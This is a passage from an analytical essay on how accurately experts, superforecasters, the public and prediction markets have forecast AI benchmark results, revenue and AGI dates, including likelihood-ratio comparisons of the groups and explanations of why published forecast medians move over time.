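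On the weapons question, many respondents argued that a model would struggle to develop a truly new kind of threat, and Epoch AI agrees that no model had done so. But a model could also reach the high level by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. The forecast was wrong because respondents did not expect this.

Specialists had made a similar mistake. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, posted in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and biology experts about AI's performance on a test of virology knowledge. Both groups expected AI to reach expert level much later than it did. Epoch AI says they drastically underestimated uplift, the extra ability AI gives someone trying to make a biological weapon, but strictly they underestimated a test score. A model can answer hard laboratory questions without making a beginner competent in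 a laboratory, so the result is better evidence about how these groups forecast benchmarks than about how they forecast attacks.

The study is still useful because the biologists underestimated AI despite knowing the subject. Knowing what the test demanded may even have made them think AI was further from passing it. Paul Christiano gave a similar explanation for his low first guess about the Olympiad.

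### The same questions on Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus and Manifold both copied questions from the survey, which should allow a direct comparison between groups, but hardly anyone forecast on the copies.

Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* had only three to five forecasters per question in a copy from some point in 2025:

| Question | Metaculus (3 to 5 people) | AI Digest survey | Result |
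|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.3% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62.3% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 52.3% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 14% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue | $19.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

All six Metaculus figures were too low. They were closer to the actual results than the survey's on SWE-bench Verified and revenue, about as close on Cybench, and further away on the rest. The FrontierMath figure is below the score OpenAI had already reported for o3, so the forecasters either answered before the announcement, never updated, or doubted that the score would count. There were so few forecasters that one person's answers could account for most of the difference from the survey. These numbers shouldn't count for or against Metaculus's main community predictions, which come from hundreds of forecasters.

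Manifold's copy of the RE-Bench question, *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, also had few traders. In January 2025, they gave 19% to the range from 1.0 to 1.2, where the result fell, and about 61% to scores of 1.2 or more. They were therefore too optimistic, while the Metaculus forecasters were too pessimistic and the survey was about right.

### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

LEAP's fourth wave ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. One question asked forecasters to predict the best accuracy on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test that takes its problems from programming contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. Its organisers keep adding new problems so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that the best model solved none of the hard problems without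 outside tools.

The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute says the question will now resolve at 33% or higher, whatever models score on later problem sets. By those rules, the 2026 forecast was less than half the eventual result, and AI had matched the 2030 forecast five years early.

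The miss is probably smaller than this sounds. A reader pointed out under the institute's article that the set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five of them. When the panel was answering, four models had solved one problem each, three different problems in all. GPT-5.2 solved two that no earlier model had. A score of five out of 15 is also consistent with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. And because the question counts the best result on any set, a lucky run on one small set raises the outcome permanently. Panelists who were thinking about how models would do on the harder or newer problems of 2026 may have misjudged how the question would resolve more than they misjudged AI.

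The eighth wave, in spring 2026, also included a question about METR's 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which reached 3.1 hours.

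As the Forecasting Research Institute notes, more than seven months of the year remained. The public's median was already too low. For the experts' median to be exactly right, the record could rise by only about 10% between May and the end of December, after doubling in less than three weeks. That looks unlikely, although METR might publish few further measurements because tasks this long are difficult to build and test. All three groups' medians were within half an hour of each other, but that agreement did not make them reliable.

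### When AI would match the superforecasters

In LEAP's fifth wave, panelists predicted when AI would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own test of how well AI systems forecast. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports median predictions of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

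Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected to describing them as bullish. Its article cites the panelists' written reasons, in which many said that an early win for AI would not mean much. The human scores come from a single round in 2024, and AI systems answer different questions, so the comparison needs a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many of the questions are about weather, sports and financial data, where access to data helps a lot. The institute also tests many systems every two weeks, and one could eventually pass the mark by luck.

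In July 2026, five months after the institute published the wave, it announced that AI had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that this means the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from those forecasters on the benchmark. A year earlier, he had written that AI could not compete with the best humans. He now works with an AI forecasting company. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AIs second and fifth.

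LEAP's question may stay open for some time, because drawing level does not count as winning. Even so, the superforecasters' date of 2028 looks too late, and the other two groups' dates look even further off. The superforecasters were the closest of the three groups, and they were presumably the best placed to judge this question.

### Other forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran their survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion. It closed on 25 January 2026, and nobody can score it fully until the year ends.

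Some of the survey's questions have matching markets. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies the one about how quickly METR's 50% time horizon doubles. In a snapshot from March 2026, the traders' median was just under four months, and they gave an 18% chance of less than three. One trader had calculated that the question would resolve at 3.7 months if METR published nothing more, so traders were mostly betting that the recent pace would continue.

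Another Manifold market, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, put the chance that the 50% time horizon would exceed 20 hours during 2026 at 89% in April and 96% in a copy from June. Over the same period, the chance of a score of at least 80% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers rose from 86% to 99%. The best score in December 2025 had been 40.7%. These prices show that traders thought progress had been fast, but judging how well anyone had foreseen it would require the prices from the first days of January.

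Cotra is one of the few who have published a partial score for 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she writes that by early March her January forecast of the 50% time horizon seemed clearly too conservative. In the summer she decided that AI had also disproved her prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but when she checked, the case was less clear than she had thought.

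Longer forecasts from the same period have not yet resolved. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, many of whom expected AI to have saturated RE-Bench by 2027. One called a score of 1.4 very likely, and another gave it at least 50%. The score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, still short of 1.4. With only 18 participants, the pilot is too small to support strong conclusions about either group.

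### Whether everyone errs in the same direction

Forecasters, including domain experts, superforecasters, the public and AI enthusiasts, have mostly underestimated what AI can do. Forecasts were too low on the XPT's benchmark questions, the virology test, LiveCodeBench Pro, Cybench and OSWorld. The enthusiasts were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The clearest exception is SWE-bench Verified, where both the AI Digest respondents and AI 2027 overestimated scores. People who expect rapid progress can overestimate it, and they seem most likely to do so on the benchmark that gets the most attention.

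The evidence from 2026 exaggerates the pattern, though. Most of these questions ask for the best score by a certain date, and a record can only go up, so by October a forecast for the end of December can already have proved too low but can't yet have proved too high. Similarly, when a question asks when something will happen, an early arrival is visible at once, while a late one takes years to show. Nearly all the forecasts that have failed so far will therefore have underestimated progress, even if forecasters are unbiased. The 2025 survey doesn't have this problem because every question has closed. Five of its seven numerical medians were too low, two of them only slightly, and two were too high.

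The same respondents underestimated AI revenue and overestimated public concern about AI. Raising all their forecasts slightly, on the assumption that people underestimate AI, would have improved the revenue forecasts and made the public concern forecasts worse.

Forecasts are better when forecasters have recent data. The o3 announcement alone removed about 20 points of error on FrontierMath, and outdated starting figures account for roughly half of the misses on both Cybench and revenue. The quickest way to check a one-year forecast is therefore to compare the starting value its respondents saw with the best value others had published by then under the same rules.

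Yet LEAP's experts had current figures for LiveCodeBench Pro, and within weeks a model scored more than double their forecast. They and the AI Digest respondents answered different questions, so comparing the two groups doesn't show whether the time horizon or the people made the difference. Once LEAP's repeated questions resolve, they could separate these effects, because the same panelists will have forecast the same result over different time horizons.

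## Decide how much a track record should count

On all four AI results that both XPT groups forecast, the experts gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the superforecasters did. The tournament's other results greatly weaken the case for trusting experts more on AI generally, including on AGI dates.

### Accuracy over all the XPT's resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary) apart, a gap that could easily be chance. If scores follow a bell curve, someone 0.18 standard deviations above the average is at the 57th percentile.

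Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants did not beat two rules that need no knowledge of the subject, one assuming that nothing will change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule fails badly on a fast-moving benchmark. It would have given a forecast of 50% for the best MATH score, but a model had already reached 69.6% by June 2023.

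The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, enough to move someone from the middle to the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. Combining forecasts has had a similar benefit on Metaculus, where the community prediction regularly ranks in the top 10 on the leaderboard.

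Combining forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose five people forecast a benchmark score of 20%, 35%, 45%, 70% and 90%. If the result is 50%, they miss by 22 points on average, but their median misses by only 5. If the result is 95%, all five are too low. They miss by 43 points on average and the median misses by 50, so taking the median doesn't help. The XPT's AI questions were more like the second case, because most participants were too low.

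### Why the experts led on AI but not overall

Climate technology explains part of the difference. Participants expected more progress there than happened, and the experts expected the most.

| | Result in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

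On the two climate technology questions and the AI benchmarks, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The experts in the two fields were mostly different people, so the pattern may reflect something specialists share, such as knowing about promising work outsiders haven't heard of. Two climate questions are too few to establish the pattern.

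The overall tie therefore depends on the mix of questions. The experts would probably have come out ahead if half of the 38 questions had been about AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters might have if none had been. Anyone using the tournament to judge AGI forecasts has to decide which of the questions AGI resembles. It most obviously resembles the benchmark questions, but many definitions of AGI also require companies to sell a system or a panel to recognise it, and those steps can be as slow as changes in the price of hydrogen.

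### How much the four AI results are worth

A likelihood ratio is the probability one source gave to what happened, divided by the probability another source gave it. Dividing the XPT experts' probabilities by the superforecasters' gives ratios of 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU and 2.2 for QuALITY. The experts gave the Olympiad gold medal 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7.

Multiplying a ratio by the odds you started with gives your updated odds. Someone who thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of near-term AI progress starts at 1 to 1. A ratio of 3.7 makes the odds 3.7 to 1 in favour of the experts, which is a probability of 79%.

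If the four results were independent pieces of evidence, their ratios would multiply:

$$2.3 \times 3.5 \times 2.2 \times 3.7 \approx 65$$

Multiplying the four ratios gives 65, which would take the same person from 50% to 98%. (The 65 comes from the unrounded ratios. Multiplying the rounded ones gives a slightly higher figure.) If the four results were one piece of evidence counted four times, a typical ratio would be the sensible summary. The geometric mean, the fourth root of the product, is about 2.8, which would take her from 50% to 74%.

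The right figure is almost certainly between the two. The same few models set the records on several benchmarks, so a forecaster who underestimated GPT-4 on MATH was likely to underestimate it on MMLU too. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the AI experts generally expected AI to reach various abilities somewhat sooner than other participants did. All four questions therefore partly tested the same belief, that AI would improve quickly.

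But writing full proofs at an Olympiad is a different skill from answering questions about a long passage, and the gold medal depended partly on which problems the organisers set.

The exact method uses the probability each group would have given for the second result after learning the first. Suppose that, on seeing the MATH result, the superforecasters would have raised their probability for the MMLU result from 7.2% to 30%, and the experts from 25% to 50%. The MMLU result would then have favored the experts by a ratio of only 1.7, not 3.5. These revised probabilities are invented, because the XPT didn't collect them.

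### Why the ratios favour whoever expected faster progress

The ratios for the three benchmarks have a further problem. The published probabilities are presumably for a score at least as high as the actual one, so the ratios tend to favour the group that expected higher scores, even if its forecast was less accurate. Suppose the experts' median is 80% and the superforecasters' is 65%, with equally wide ranges. If the score turns out to be 65%, the superforecasters' median was exactly right, but the ratio favours the experts because they gave a higher probability to a score of at least 65%.

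A fairer ratio compares the probability each group gave to a narrow range around the actual score. If both groups' forecasts were bell curves of equal width, the published percentages imply ratios of about 1.8 for MATH, 2.3 for MMLU and 1.4 for QuALITY. The experts still lead, because all three results were above both groups' medians and the experts' medians were closer. With the Olympiad's ratio of 3.7 included, the product of the four ratios falls from 65 to about 21 and their geometric mean from 2.8 to 2.1. Scores can't exceed 100%, so a bell curve is only a rough fit.

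The XPT's Olympiad question asked for a year, so it has the usual bias of date questions, which is that events that happen early get scored before those that happen late. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows this bias in 435,259 Metaculus forecasts about 2,018 events, collected in August 2024. Its remedy is to exclude every event whose scheduled date has not arrived, even if the event has already happened.

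The remedy for the Olympiad question is to fix the date in advance, score both groups on whether an AI would win gold by 2025, and count the result either way. Had no AI won, the superforecasters would have scored better, but by a ratio of only 1.07, since they gave that outcome a probability of 97.7% and the experts gave it 91.4%. The question could therefore move the odds a long way toward the experts or slightly toward the superforecasters, which is fair as long as it counts in both cases. If it counts only when an AI wins, it can only favour the people who expected faster progress.

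The formula for the effective number of sources also works for questions, so four questions whose results have an average correlation of $r$ are worth about $4/(1+3r)$ independent ones. Raising the geometric mean to that power gives a rough overall ratio.

| Correlation between the results | Equivalent number of independent questions | Overall ratio, published probabilities | Overall ratio, adjusted for thresholds |
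|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

Nobody knows the correlation, but 0.3 to 0.6 seems plausible for benchmarks that the same models tend to beat. The overall ratio is then between 3 and 9. This is real evidence for the experts' view of AI progress between 2022 and 2025, though a reader who was confident in the superforecasters beforehand could reasonably remain so. The 38 questions also included other indicators of AI progress, and adding them could raise or lower the ratio.

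### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Metaculus has a longer public record on AI than either XPT group. Several people have analysed it, and their results seem to conflict, mostly because they scored different questions.

*Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) reported an average Brier score of 0.126 for the community prediction on all of the site's questions and 0.237 on its "artificial intelligence" category. Grilo called the AI forecasts close to random, because answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Metaculus replied in May 2023 that this category held only some of its AI questions. Over all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions on AI, the score was 0.207. *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) had already reported nearly the same result, 0.210 for the 64 questions and 0.234 for the narrower category. Grilo pointed out that giving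 54% to the right answer every time would also score 0.210.

The argument was mainly about whether 0.21 is a good score. Metaculus argued that the questions were hard. In its simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 on the same questions nearly a quarter of the time. That defends the crowd's calibration, but it is little evidence that the forecasts were useful. If most of them were near 50%, they could be perfectly calibrated and still not help a reader much.

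Metaculus did better on questions that ask for a quantity. It scored those with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier score over every yes-or-no question of the form "will the answer be at most $x$?". On 88 such AI questions, the community prediction scored 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. At the time, Metaculus also published the Metaculus prediction, which gave more weight to users with good records and pushed the result further from 50%. Compared with the community prediction, it did better on the yes-or-no questions, scoring 0.182, and slightly worse on quantities, scoring 0.103.

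Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, studied a set of questions funded by Open Philanthropy, 69 of which had resolved by June 2023. Overall, the Metaculus prediction was not systematically too high or too low, but it was too low on benchmarks, too high on computing hardware and the number of research papers, and slightly too high on economic indicators. A temporary jump in graphics chip prices caused some of the hardware errors. Prieto thought it 80% likely that Metaculus really had been underestimating benchmarks, but expected forecasters to have learned from this.

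This is close to the XPT's results, in which forecasters underestimated AI systems on tests and overestimated several slower kinds of progress. Prieto summarises an earlier analysis, from July 2021, of a different set of 64 AI questions as finding weak, inconclusive evidence that Metaculus expected faster progress than occurred. These results don't necessarily conflict, since the 2021 analysis combined many kinds of question and came before the models that broke the benchmark records.

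Prieto's analysis of Metaculus's AI questions appears to be the most recent, and most of his questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A newer paper, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), reports a Brier score of 0.084 for the community prediction on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions, against 0.161 to 0.183 for three AI models. The paper doesn't score AI questions separately, so its 0.084 doesn't show an improvement from 0.207.

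### Why these scores can't go beside the XPT's

The Metaculus figures are averages over the whole life of a question. Users keep updating until it closes, so part of the score comes from forecasts made when the answer was nearly known. XPT participants gave their final forecasts in October 2022, two years or more before most of their AI questions resolved. Grilo, replying to a comment on his first article, listed the community prediction's score at fixed times before resolution:

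| Time before resolution | Brier score, all questions | Brier score, "artificial intelligence" category | AI questions scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 | 0.198 | 46 |
| 1 month | 0.112 | 0.205 | 40 |
| 6 months | 0.127 | 0.240 | 21 |
| 1 year | 0.145 | 0.254 | 13 |

A year ahead, the crowd did no better on these AI questions than answering 50% every time. Only 13 questions had been open that long, and they weren't the same mix as the others, so the longer horizon may not explain all of the decline. Only one had been open for three years, so there is hardly any evidence of how accurate Metaculus's yes-or-no AI forecasts are over horizons as long as the XPT's.

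The questions also differ in difficulty. A Brier score of 0.2 is poor on questions about unlikely events but good on questions where even the best forecaster would give a probability near 50%. The XPT's gap of 0.18 standard deviations avoids that problem because everyone compared had answered questions from the same tournament. However, it can't be converted into a Brier score for an outside crowd.

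The two sources can be compared only on the same question at the same date. For the XPT's benchmarks, the reader has to find a Metaculus question with matching rules, take the crowd's probability curve as it stood on 31 October 2022, and calculate the likelihood ratio against each XPT group. If the question asks when something will happen, the reader also has to choose the cutoff before looking at the outcome.

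### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

People often give extra weight to AGI dates from forecasters with excellent short-range records. Sarma and colleagues note that an Epoch AI review rated Samotsvety's AGI dates the most methodologically credible of the judgment-based forecasts it covered. The Forecasting Research Institute tested one version of this idea in the XPT by checking whether participants who were more accurate on the 38 resolved questions held different views about long-run risks. Every correlation was close to zero and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants also did not differ consistently from the rest in their estimates of risk by 2100.

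This test differs from the one in which participants who were best at predicting each other's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. People who are good at predicting their colleagues' forecasts may not be good at predicting events.

The test could have missed a modest link. With 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 would usually not be statistically significant. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and the noise weakens the measured correlation. If only 30% of the variation in measured accuracy reflected real skill, a true correlation of 0.25 would show up as about 0.14. Most of the questions weren't about AI, so the test didn't measure whether people who forecast AI well have different views about AI risk.

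The institute tested risk estimates, but the same doubt applies to AGI dates. A forecaster's date for AGI depends on how fast they expect AI to improve and how much improvement they think AGI needs. Benchmark questions test only their view of how fast AI will improve. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark results no more accurately than people who expected it later, which suggests that they disagreed mainly about how much improvement is needed. Metaculus warns that a good record on its AI questions doesn't guarantee a good forecast on any specific one.

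The XPT's AGI question was a list of tests, including exam questions and programming problems, so a group that underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU might well have underestimated progress toward that milestone too. The connection is weaker for LEAP's question, which is about AI outperforming professionals in whole occupations.

Suppose a reader initially has no preference between the XPT experts' date of 2046 and the superforecasters' 2060. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the four AI results bear on AGI as strongly as on near-term progress, and a 70% chance that they don't bear on it at all. She should then give the experts' date a probability of 57% if the likelihood ratio is 2.8, or 65% if the ratio is 65. If she puts the chance of relevance at 80%, the probabilities rise to 69% and 89%. Treating the four questions as independent therefore makes little difference unless she is fairly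 sure that benchmark results bear on AGI.

The track record also supports the view that AI is progressing quickly, rather than trust in experts as such. In 2022 the experts gave the earlier AGI date, but on LEAP's question in 2026 the superforecasters' date was three years earlier than the experts'. Favoring the group that had been closer on AI would now mean choosing the experts, while favoring the faster view would mean choosing the superforecasters, though the dates are so close that the choice matters little.

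The next large group of XPT questions will provide more evidence when it resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will favor the experts by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters by 99 to 91, or about 1.09, which is too small to matter much in deciding which group to trust on dates after 2030.

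## Check how old each forecast is and how fast its source revises

An AGI forecast reflects what a group thought when its members answered. The XPT superforecasters' forecast of 2060 is four years old and predates ChatGPT. ESPAI's forecast of 2042 dates from December 2024, though AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. Age matters most for groups whose opinions change quickly, so readers also need to know how fast each source revises. The gap between a source's successive forecasts can be a misleading measure of this, because a forecast can move even if nobody has changed their mind.

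### Why a published date moves

The best way to measure revision is to ask the same people the same question before and after a dated event, such as a model release. If the respondents change between rounds, the median can move even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose five people forecast AGI in 2035, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2070, so the median is 2050. In the next round, the last two don't reply, and two new respondents say 2038 and 2045. The median is now 2040, although nobody has revised their forecast.

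Dates also slip because time passes. Suppose that in January 2025 a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in each of the next five years, so her median is the middle of 2027. A year later it hasn't arrived. The four remaining years now have a 25% chance each, and her median is the end of 2027. She has moved it six months later without becoming any more pessimistic about AI. If $F(x)$ is the chance she originally gave to arrival by date $x$, and $s$ is today's date, her new median $m$ satisfies

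$$F(m) = \frac{1 + F(s)}{2}$$

The shift is larger when the original curve has a long tail of late dates, as most AGI forecasts do.

If an event hasn't happened yet, the passage of time alone can only push its forecast date later. On questions with a fixed deadline, such as AI's impact by 2040, the passage of time lowers estimates because less time remains. If a forecast date moves earlier, or the estimated chance by 2040 rises, forecasters must have changed their minds or different people must be forecasting.

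### Metaculus's two AGI medians since 2020

The table tracks the median forecasts on Metaculus' weak and strong general AI questions. It draws on archived copies of *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and on secondary sources. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported both medians in 2023, after GPT-4's release. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, saved a copy of the strong question in March 2026.

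| When | Weak question | Strong question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 | About 2070 | The Decoder (weak), 80,000 Hours (strong) |
| Around spring 2022 | | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| Around spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Copy stored in February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | | Metaculus |
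| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony's question page (weak), Metaculus (strong) |
| February 2026 | | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |

About two thirds of the fall in the strong question's AGI date came before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, though ChatGPT usually gets the credit. The median moved about 17 years earlier between spring and October 2022, after a run of new models that included Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gato, and another eight or nine years earlier by the following spring. The weak question's median had already fallen to 2028 by October 2022, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 together brought it forward only about two more years.

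The effect of o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, is harder to see. 80,000 Hours says that the strong median rose by two years in the year to February 2026, which implies a median of about 2031 in early 2025. The copy stored in February 2025 shows mid-2032, so its figures may have been several months old when it was stored. If so, the strong median fell by a year or so around the time of the announcement. The weak median fell by about five months between that copy and July 2025.

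METR published a record time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, but the median forecast on the strong question hardly changed. It was September 2032 in mid-March and October 2032 in late July. The passage of time alone would have pushed the median back a few months, so forecasters may have come to expect slightly faster AI progress, but the shift was much smaller than in 2022.

The July figures predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. A reader can estimate its effect on the forecast by comparing the question's value at the end of August with its value about a month later, when the most active users have probably updated.

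Published summaries often mix figures of different ages. The text of 80,000 Hours' review reports Metaculus's February 2026 forecast of a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, but its summary table still gives 2027, from the January 2025 forecast. A caption in the same review says the forecast fell from 50 years to five but doesn't mention the later rise. Sarma and colleagues also cite the fall from 50 years to five in a 2026 report.

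### Why "weakly general AI" slipped to 2028

Between the copies of 31 August 2025 and 26 July 2026, the weak question's median moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028. This looks like a crowd losing confidence in AI during a year of rapid progress. The August 2025 copy also gives quartiles, which make it possible to estimate how much of the move came from waiting:

1. The curve reached 25% on 9 January 2026 and 50% on 19 April 2027. A straight line between these points gives a 36% chance of arrival by 26 July 2026.
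2. The question was still open on that date, so the other 64% of the probability remained. Half of 64% is 32%, so the new median is where the old curve reached 68%.
3. The old curve reached 75% on 5 June 2030, which puts the 68% point in about July 2029.

If the crowd had kept its August 2025 curve and only allowed for the passing of time, its median would have moved to about July 2029. It moved only to 23 August 2028, about 11 months earlier. The time-adjusted curve gives a 39% chance of arrival by that date, compared with the crowd's 50%.

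So the drift doesn't show that forecasters came to expect slower progress. If anything, they came to expect faster progress. Part of the 11 months may not be real, though, because users who stop visiting don't revise their curves. This can leave some probability on dates that have passed, which makes the displayed median too early.

New forecasters could also have moved the figure. The question had 1,674 forecasters in August 2025 and about 1,800 in July 2026, so roughly a hundred people joined. Metaculus weights recent forecasts so heavily that the newest hundred of 1,800 forecasts carry about 70% of the weight. If most of the newcomers forecast shortly before the July copy, they could largely determine the median. Metaculus has everyone's forecast history and could settle this by publishing the median of the users who forecast both before and after a chosen date.

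The explanations that users posted are little help. A copy of the page from 30 October 2025, when the median was halfway through its move, lists five "key factors". The top one, with 27 votes, is a Chinese war over Taiwan before weakly general AI arrives, which is labelled as making the date *earlier*. The second, with 22 votes, is an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, which is presumably a joke. The two about the supply of computing power, one on grid delays and chip export controls and the other on long-term data-centre contracts, had no votes.

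The weak question's Atari test may be a better explanation, since companies have little reason to run it. A forecaster who sees another year pass without an attempt should move her date later, however good the models are. The strong question doesn't include the game, and its median moved eight months earlier between October 2025 and July 2026, while the weak question's moved ten months later.

Much of the strong question's drift during 2025 was probably also due to time passing without AGI. In January 2025 its forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, so they must have put several percentage points on 2025. Because the forecast had a long tail of later dates, removing those points could move the median a year or two later.

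### ESPAI's waves

ESPAI updates more slowly. Its question wording has stayed nearly identical between rounds, which removes one source of spurious change. Its last three rounds were evenly spaced, about 14 months apart.

| Round | HLMI | Years away | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

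Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' HLMI date hardly moved, while their date for the automation of every occupation (FAOL) moved 26 years later. HLMI then moved 13 years earlier in one 14-month interval and five years earlier in the next, and FAOL moved 48 years earlier and then 18. On both questions, the second shift was a little over a third of the first. Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 round, a difference too small to matter here.

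The 13-year drop comes from comparing two different samples. AI Impacts notes in its summary that the 2022 survey drew on two venues and the 2023 survey on six, so the second included many people whom the first could not have. Recalculating the 2023 date using only respondents from the two original venues would show how much this matters. The wider sample is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because events in those 14 months gave people good reason to expect earlier dates, but it could have made the drop look a few years larger or smaller.

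The five-year drop is a cleaner comparison because AI Impacts used the same six venues, though it invited a new year's authors and the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. The leading AI companies also now publish less at these venues. If their researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, as their bosses say they do, each round has lost some of the people with the earliest dates, and a matched panel might have moved by more than five years.

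The risk estimates also changed. In the 2023 round, the median estimate of the chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for December 2024.

The median probably exaggerates the change, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers. If 49% of respondents say 10% or more and most of the others say 5% or less, the median is 5%, but it jumps to 10% once 51% say 10% or more. Across all three versions of the question in the 2024 round, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%. A shift of a few percentage points in that share could have doubled the published figure.

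Rounding may have produced a change in the other direction on Metaculus. The displayed chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI fell from 2%, with 142 forecasters, to 1%, with 168 forecasters in July 2026, but the underlying figure may hardly have moved.

### Twenty-one months in a drawer

Grace and colleagues released a preprint within three months of the October 2023 survey, but AI Impacts took 21 months to publish the December 2024 survey. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked for something newer than the available surveys. Katja Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon, and they appeared 14 months later.

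Because of the delay, the newest large expert survey that Sarma and colleagues could cite in early 2026 was the 2023 one, with its date of 2047, even though researchers had answered a newer one more than a year before. They warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s, and recommend following several indicators in real time. ESPAI's latest results were nearly two years old when they came out.

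At least one of the survey's answers may have been out of date before publication. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median researcher in December 2024 expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, the month the survey was published, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the solution, which may take years. Even so, the 2054 forecast is not a reliable guide to what researchers think in autumn 2026.

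A group can revise its forecast in the right direction and still be too slow. In 2022 researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027. A year later they said 2025, but 80,000 Hours thinks AI could arguably already do this in 2023.

### LEAP's repeated question

LEAP is the only one of these sources to have published a revision by a matched panel. In summer 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They answered on the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies from 1 to 10. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century") and agriculture at level 9 ("technology of the millennium"). Level 10 covers changes as large as the rise of humans.

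Each panelist divided 100% among the levels, which gives an expected level. 264 experts and superforecasters answered both surveys. The institute also reports the change for the public.

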